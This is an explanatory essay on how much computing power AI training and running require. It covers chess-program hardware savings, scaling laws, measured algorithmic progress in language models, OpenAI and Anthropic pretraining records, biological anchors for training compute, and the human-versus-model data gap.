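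The size of the saving depends on which older program Stockfish is compared with. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, 44,000 times the 68 MIPS that Stockfish needed. But his conversion from special chess chips to ordinary instructions was rough, and Deep Blue relied on brute force. The researcher put the largest saving over the best ordinary PC programs of the time at 100 to 1,000 times, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. A reader of the results thought the saving over programs from around 2000 was nearer 30 times. Using the 68 MIPS figure also lowers Moravec's estimate of how efficiently Kasparov used his brain at chess from 1/30 to less than one in a million.

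Nobody ran Stockfish on a real 486. The tests gave it a gigabyte of memory, which almost no PC had in 1994, though it gains little from extra memory. Counting instructions also overstates how well old processors would perform. In one set of benchmarks, a modern AMD chip examined 47 positions per million instructions, while a 150-megahertz Pentium examined 20. Correcting for this would roughly double the requirement and move the date a year or two later, to just before Deep Blue's win.

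The saving was also smaller on even older machines, because a very slow computer can examine so few positions that no program plays well on it. The researcher guessed that future chess programs would never cut the computing power needed by more than a factor of 1,000. Better algorithms may save more than that on other tasks, or nothing. As one commenter pointed out, the obvious way to add two binary numbers is already nearly the best possible, so a better algorithm could never have saved much hardware. Nobody knows how much hardware better algorithms could save for general intelligence.

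### Measuring progress in language models

For language models, researchers usually measure performance by *loss*, which is a number for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and researchers call the resulting curve a scaling law. They can then compare two methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = compute the old method would need ÷ compute the new method used

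where both reach the same loss. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, it works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. The gain is

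10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

The newer model therefore has ten times the effective compute of the older one. A factor of 3 came from hardware and a factor of 3.3 from better methods.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition network as good as AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published systems in 2024 and found that the compute requirement fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year, which compounded to about 22,000 over roughly a decade. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper also led by Ho, put the results of many tests on a common scale. Genewein and colleagues cite its estimate for modern models, a factor of about 6 a year. Over five years, a factor of 3 a year comes to 243, and a factor of 6 comes to almost 7,800.

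These figures come from comparing systems that different people built at different times, while budgets grew and methods improved, so it is hard to tell how much the methods contributed. Controlled experiments can separate the effects of budgets and methods, and their results have been rather different.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most components saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from a new type of network, gave a 21.7-fold saving, but testing everything together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Including other groups' estimates for changes the researchers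 hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the answer seems to lie in the new type of network. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs ("long short-term memory" networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Transformers, which have since replaced them, can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, C:

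loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Increasing compute tenfold cuts a modern transformer's avoidable loss by 19% but an LSTM's by only 14%, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach 4.4, a transformer needs around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the LSTM needed 29 times as much. On these curves, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

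The two kinds of transformer, by contrast, have almost the same exponent. The changes made since 2017 to activation functions, normalisation and similar components help by about the same factor at every scale the researchers tested. The advantage of one common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training) over another is also about the same at those scales.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other improvement that depends on scale. An influential 2020 paper from OpenAI had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. Chinchilla's own scaling law implies that following the 2022 advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable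 model in 2023, and by more at larger scales.

At the same budget, the extrapolated curves put the advantage of transformers over LSTMs at 352. All the changes that help equally at every scale contribute another 2.6. Together these come to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The total is a factor of 3,360 before rounding, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the two improvements that depend on scale. The gap between this and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, many small inventions or errors in either estimate. The 22,000 figure may well be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for budgets and methods improving together could lower it about tenfold.

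The 3,360 figure is very uncertain because it extends the curves nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest networks in the experiment, which used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 36,000. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The evidence that the lead grows is stronger than the evidence for its size, because the lead already grows within the measured range.

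### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which seems to have mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newer text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Since the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

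The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models. Bad pages take up capacity that a small network needs for good ones, while a large network has capacity to spare. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a bigger, messier collection. If they are right, better data helps most at small budgets, unlike the switch to transformers. But they scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and it isn't clear that the same savings would appear in harder work.

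### What is left for a small budget

Gundlach and colleagues' results make it much less likely that another decade of better algorithms could bring today's largest training runs within reach of modest hardware, such as a university department's, even if algorithms have produced a 22,000-fold saving in the past decade. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. The gains in the thousands went to developers who were also using far more compute.

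Yearly rates also depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with model size, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. A developer who already uses transformers gains nothing from their growing advantage over LSTMs.

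All of this applies to training. A small machine can still run a network that was trained on a large one, and the models that now run on gaming cards show how capable such a network can be. It therefore seems more likely that a home computer could run a human-level AI than that it could train one.

Davidson's essay takes up a different case, that of a company with an enormous amount of compute that stops growing. Some researchers expect that once AI can do AI research, better software alone could produce faster and faster progress, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Whether their models predict one depends on a ratio:

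r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

When r is high enough, each software improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Critics object that measured efficiency grew partly because compute was growing. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design early, scales up a thousandfold and then measures the saving, it credits the algorithm with a larger gain than the algorithm would have produced on the original hardware.

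Davidson agrees that this makes r look too high, but he thinks the error is small. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods with their own from a few months or a year earlier, and that their training runs grow perhaps threefold in that time rather than a thousandfold. To remove the error, the company in his earlier example would have to train a model with its 2026 methods but only the 10²⁵ FLOP of 2025. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the true gain is 2.5 instead of 3.3. Only the companies have the real data, and Davidson calls on them to publish it.

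If his guess about their methods is right, this is a good answer to the critics. But it doesn't help someone with little hardware, because the 2.5 figure is the gain from the new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. In his own example, a developer with 10²⁰ FLOP would save only about 10% by adopting mixture-of-experts.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

The companies did release some data in late 2026. Their models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict a huge amount of text, and then through further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of the first stage. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. His measure is

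log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. It is another name for the usual loss. OpenAI measured it for 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

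The decline was far from steady. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. Pretraining then began to improve quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

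Under a scaling law, we would expect the opposite. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss, so with steady growth in compute the absolute reductions should get smaller. Better algorithms could explain the change, and so could hardware that had been sitting unused. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of compute almost at once. If so, part of the sudden drop came from hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break may be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

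Converting the drop into a compute-equivalent gain requires a number that nobody has. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself sees in his measure, and one of them is that its floor, the lowest value any model could reach, is unknown. Suppose OpenAI's models followed a scaling law with the same exponent as Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformers. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then be worth an increase in effective compute of

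((0.91 − floor) ÷ (0.76 − floor))^(1 ÷ 0.093)

This is 21 if the floor is 0.3, about 130 if it is 0.5 and about 1,200 if it is 0.6. Even then, no one could work out the share due to algorithms unless OpenAI said how much actual compute it used.

### Anthropic's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supplied some of that missing information in a reply to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's pretraining record. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

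Our World in Data, using a database kept by Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010. Its highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is at least nine times what most of the year's Claude models used. This comparison is shaky because it sets Anthropic's own figure against an outside estimate, and Kaplan says that outside estimates for Claude have usually been too high. In a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that some of the models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledges that it can't see their data.

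The upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training compute shows that the leading models of 2026 don't owe their abilities mainly to record-breaking training runs. That limit is still over 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. To calculate the rate of algorithmic progress, we would also need Anthropic to say how much compute its older methods would have needed to produce equally good models.

Outside estimates allow a rough check of Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 each year and that spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, so physical compute grows by a factor of 3.75. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they account for 45% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. At a factor of 6, they account for 58%. Kaplan's claim therefore fits the later estimate by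 Ho's team better than the earlier one.

Much of the progress doesn't show up in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, so part of that gain shifts compute from training to use instead of saving it.

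Conversely, a large improvement in pretraining may do less for a model's abilities than one might expect. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated the speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining at four to ten times, but measures of the models' abilities showed no comparable jump. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but in the long run these programs lost to general methods, above all search and learning, that could use growing amounts of computation. In chess, many researchers had wanted programs to understand the game as people do, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already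 beaten hand-built knowledge in a competition in the 1970s. Go and computer vision later followed the same pattern.

Even if more compute always wins, a cleverer program can do more than bring forward what next year's chips would have done anyway. Sutton was comparing kinds of method, and never claimed that all general methods were equally good. His argument favours methods like the transformer, which has very little knowledge of language built in and gets more out of each increase in compute than the LSTM does. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured can be read as a test of how well a method follows Sutton's advice.

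Patel and Han make the related point that many of the best-known inventions in model design did less to cut the compute needed for a given result than to make larger amounts of compute usable. Training very large networks used to fail because the signals that adjust their parameters grew out of control or faded away, or because the hardware ran out of memory. These inventions fixed such problems, and better algorithms of this kind increase the demand for hardware instead of replacing it.

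When hardware is scarce, a program built on chess-specific rules can be a better choice than one that learns the game itself. The 2020 chess experiment also tested Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network learned by playing against itself. On modern machines, programs of this type can beat classical ones like Stockfish 8, which follow hand-written rules. But Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish reached the same level with about half the compute.

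Learned methods can also be made efficient. Later versions of Stockfish replaced most of their hand-written scoring with a small trained network designed to run fast on ordinary processors. But chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, so programmers could spend decades refining tricks for that one game. A general AI has to cope with subjects its makers never thought about, which leaves much less scope for such shortcuts. Building one on little hardware requires a method that is both general and efficient at a small scale, whereas the methods that have succeeded in language models have mostly been efficient at a large scale.

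### Compute for experiments

Finding better algorithms takes compute as well. Researchers have many ideas, most of which don't work, and they usually can't tell which ones do without training a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

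Ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much compute with the same labour makes it 2.8 times as fast. Increasing both tenfold makes it ten times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that progress requires both researchers' ideas and the compute to test them.

Tadepalli applies this to a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year, with 80% of the speed-up due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. Outsiders have little data on this, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how the company divides up its compute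 as one of three things it has begun to report.

Improvements whose benefits grow with scale take even more compute to find, because small tests understate them. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer and all the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, from which a researcher could hardly have predicted a factor in the hundreds at larger scales. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so a researcher with a small budget would reject them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow down the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

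Small experiments are still useful. The final runs of their own study took three days on eight V100s, graphics chips from 2017, which was enough to show the transformer's lead widening. But using so little computing power left the extrapolation uncertain, with a range from 485 to 36,000. Better data may be easier to find with small experiments. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find just by training models on different collections and comparing the results.

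Finding a program can take far more computing power than running it. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play many thousands of games, and they keep only the changes that make the program win more often. A single desktop PC from 1994 could have run the resulting program, but no office in 1994 had enough PCs to carry out the search that produced it. But the search has to happen only once, and anyone can now download the result.

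## Whether learning takes more computation than a human life

A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be fast enough to run a finished AI but much too slow to train one, because learning could take far more computation than running the finished system.

The simplest way to put a number on human learning is to add up everything a brain does between birth and its most productive years. At Carlsmith's central estimate, over a billion seconds (about 32 years), that comes to

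10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A single H100 running at peak speed would need about 32 years to do as much computation, and a thousand would need about 12 days. Across Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain's rate, a lifetime would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

By the central figure, training GPT-3 took about a third of the computation in a human lifetime. The 10²⁶ FLOP that Kaplan gives as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is 100 lifetimes. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that this limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but someone replied there that the largest Claude models may have exceeded it. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 940 lifetimes.

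*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had put the gap at roughly 100,000 lifetimes. It used the same 10²⁴ FLOP for a human, but assumed that training runs would keep growing at their historical rate until GPT-6 took 10²⁹ FLOP, and that GPT-6 would be as capable as a person. The real GPT-6 seems to have taken about a hundredth of that computation. The assumption about capability still matters, because no model in Hong's late-2026 test of office work met the standard for an employee. If full human ability takes a much bigger training run, the gap will widen again, though better algorithms would narrow it.

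### Counting evolution

Newborns inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so perhaps evolution did most of the training and childhood only finishes it. Comparing a training run with one lifetime leaves out any training done by evolution. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, makes the comparison both with one lifetime and with evolution. It estimates how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The "anchors" are quantities from biology that might indicate the answer.

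For evolution, she started from the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals alive at any time have been tiny, so she took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, at 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumed a population of 10²¹:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure, and Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II better than nearly all people, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. On her estimate, evolution used that much every hundredth of a second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Evolution also wasted a lot of computation, because population sizes depended on how many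 animals a habitat could feed, and survival was a noisy test of how good a brain was. However, her total covers only nervous systems, and a simulation might also have to compute the environment the animals lived in.

The human genome is also too small to contain a trained brain. Its 750 megabytes are a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses could store. That leaves room for rules for growing a brain, a way of learning and a few head starts, such as a readiness to recognise faces. Byrnes compares the genome to the source code of a learning program. On that view, evolution's compute corresponds to the research that finds a good program, and one childhood corresponds to one training run. Engineers have to do both, but they need to do the research only once and don't have to search as blindly as evolution did.

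Cotra put most weight on estimates between these two extremes, which she based on how neural networks learn. She assumed a network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Its training compute is

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Larger networks need more data points. The "seconds per data point" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, but learning to master new professions might take years of experience per data point. This was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. The weights in this table come from a summary by Epoch AI:

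| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that all of these are too low.

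The genome estimate supposes that engineers could search among compact designs, as evolution did. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse-sized version should have been cheap. At 10¹¹ FLOP per second of experience, an hour per data point and one data point for each of 750 million parameters, it would take

10¹¹ × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

or a little over $2 million. Yet in 2020 nobody had a system that could pick up a complicated new game in a few minutes.

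### Cotra's doubts and Byrnes's answers

The table's lifetime figure is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs. Cotra first multiplied the brain's total by 1,000 because she expected engineers to be less efficient than nature. She then raised the median further by treating as very unlikely the amounts of compute that companies had already tried.

Byrnes replied in 2021 in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. For the sake of argument, he assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but hadn't found it yet. He didn't fully believe these assumptions, and Cotra had more or less rejected them.

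One of her reasons was that AI systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of practice, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program had 200. Byrnes answered that an algorithm like the brain's would presumably learn from about as little data as the brain does.

Cotra also thought that companies would already have built transformative AI if it cost so little. In 2019, 10²⁴ FLOP cost around $10 million, and several companies could have afforded a hundred times that. But Byrnes pointed out that companies couldn't have run the necessary algorithm if nobody had invented it yet.

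Her other argument compared human technology with nature. In a brief survey by Christiano, manufactured things tended to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like making something than running it. Byrnes objected that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already the amount a computer would need to do the brain's work. At the 5 billion FLOP per joule that Byrnes assumed, that computer would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000, to get 200 megawatts, on the grounds that machines use more energy than living things would count that inefficiency again.

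Byrnes expected the true factor to be well below one once engineers had spent a few years improving the software. He reasoned that running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the brain circuit that carries it out, just as multiplying two numbers takes less than simulating a calculator. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine function could replace a circuit of about 30 neurons that only sends a wave of activity around a loop. Under his assumptions, he gave at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

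Byrnes also asked whether training would take 30 years. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times as large would take 140 days on the same hardware. Fitting 30 years of experience into that time means processing about 80 seconds of experience per second. Traffic between chips might slow it down. But if 400 chips each handled a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay inside one chip, and by his rough count the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the brain's total. Training would take much longer if an AI had to learn by handling real objects and talking to people at human speed, but Byrnes thinks videos, books and simulated worlds could replace nearly all of that.

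His replies show that Cotra's evidence about neural networks may not apply to a different kind of algorithm, but they don't show that such an algorithm exists. Ordinary neural networks have come further than most of her estimates implied. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, 10²⁶ FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ with the methods she was considering, or 5 × 10³⁰ if they have improved sixfold a year. Both figures fall between her lifetime estimate and her lowest estimate for neural networks, though today's models may not yet be transformative in her sense. Algorithms improved faster than she expected, according to a 2025 review cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

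### Twenty to one, or hundreds of millions to one

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out an odd difference between people and AI in how much compute learning takes. A human brain uses about 20 times as much compute growing from a newborn's into a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it then uses in a year. For AI, he reports, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the ratio of training compute to a year's running compute at "several hundred million".

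Most of the difference comes from the amount of data. With the backward pass included, training a language model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running it. So, leaving out reinforcement learning,

training compute ÷ compute for a year's work = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens in a year's work

The ratio of training computation to the computation needed to run a model for a year doesn't depend on the model's size, because both grow in proportion to it. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running. A model that runs without a break at 50 tokens a second processes 1.6 billion tokens a year, so if it learned from 100 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 190,000. At a person's pace of three tokens a second, a ratio of 300 million would mean learning from nearly 10¹⁶ tokens, so Karnofsky's figure fits much larger training runs than today's. A person's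 ratio is only 20 because an engineer's entire training is 20 years of experience.

Byrnes has no firm explanation for why people need so little, beyond the fact that brains and language models use different algorithms. He also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that brains are undertrained for their size. The Chinchilla researchers' advice amounts to about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Someone reading three tokens a second without sleeping would take about 20 million years to read that many. Early humans who delayed having children until they had learned that much would have died before reproducing, so evolution produced large brains that train on too little data for their size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument with a smaller estimate, that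 the best training for a human brain would use 10,000 times the data of one lifetime.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He believes the brain holds far less information than its synapse count suggests, which would make the ideal education much shorter. People also seem to plateau in many skills, which an undertrained network shouldn't do, though ageing makes that evidence hard to interpret. And a rule fitted to transformers may not apply to the cortex.

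If Shulman is right, people learn from little data but use more compute than they need to. A smaller network trained for longer on more data could then reach the same ability with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the compute used in a human lifetime would not be the minimum for training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches roughly this conclusion, and adds that brains can't reuse one set of learned connections in many places, as some artificial networks can.

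A ratio of 20 would also make training possible for far more people. At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years of learning takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand RTX 4090 gaming cards could do that in nine days at full speed, if engineers could divide up the work efficiently.

### Words heard and tokens read

A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a leading model, which is between 50,000 and about a million times as many. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude for the models of that time. Vision systems also seem to need more data than people do. Orhan (2022), in *How much human-like visual experience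 do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that they would need several orders of magnitude more visual experience than a human lifetime provides to recognise objects as well as people do.

The gap in data is much wider than the gap in compute because a brain does far more processing for each word. A lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 200 million tokens is 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100 trillion tokens uses 10¹² FLOP per token, about 5,000 times less. Much of the brain's processing has nothing to do with words, but people may be using extra computation to make up for having less data.

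Frank suggests that children might need fewer words because they already have some concepts, can see and touch what people talk about, and can interact with the speakers. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the senses explain much. Counting everything a child sees and hears might raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general. Inherited knowledge can't explain why models still learn slowly after pretraining, either. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill.

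Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a model as big as the brain would close the gap. Chinchilla's scaling law suggests otherwise. For N parameters and D tokens,

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where E is the unavoidable loss, and A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the term for size is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow 1.82-fold without raising the total loss, and the model would need less data by a factor of

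1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Dwarkesh Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. This also counts against Shulman's explanation, because under the law he relies on, size alone can't make a network learn from as little data as a person does. But the law describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. The AI researcher Albert Gu argues in *More learning, less data* that human learning shows that some better combination of algorithm, objective and architecture exists.

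In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University tested how much extra compute can make up for scarce text. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens, which is about a childhood's worth, and set no limit on compute. With the usual methods, making the network larger and repeating the text eventually made the results worse, because the network fitted the quirks of its small sample. Penalizing large parameters 30 times as strongly as usual prevented this, and combining the predictions of several separately trained networks improved the results further. The team extrapolated that, with unlimited compute, their best method would do as well as a standard one trained on about five times as much text.

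The same year, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in any order. These models kept improving on repeated text long after ordinary models had stopped, and overtook the ordinary models when given enough compute. Such gains matter to a company that is running out of text, but a factor of 5 or 10 would only reduce a gap of 50,000 to 10,000 or 5,000.

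### One training run, many copies

Every human engineer has to learn engineering from the beginning, but an AI company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows. The training compute per worker is therefore the total training compute divided by the number of copies. If a training run took 10²⁶ FLOP and each copy did one person's work, 100 copies would bring the figure down to 10²⁴ FLOP per worker, the same as a human lifetime. A million copies would bring it down to 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 28 hours of a brain's processing. Even a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would match the human lifetime figure at 100,000 copies.

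If training an AI takes far more compute than running it, the hardware that trained it can run many copies as soon as training ends. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts three months uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, the same machines could run 1.3 million copies of a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, each at 50 tokens a second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the number of copies could then grow 25-fold a year, because running a model of fixed ability was becoming ten times as efficient each year and the compute for running models was growing 2.5-fold.

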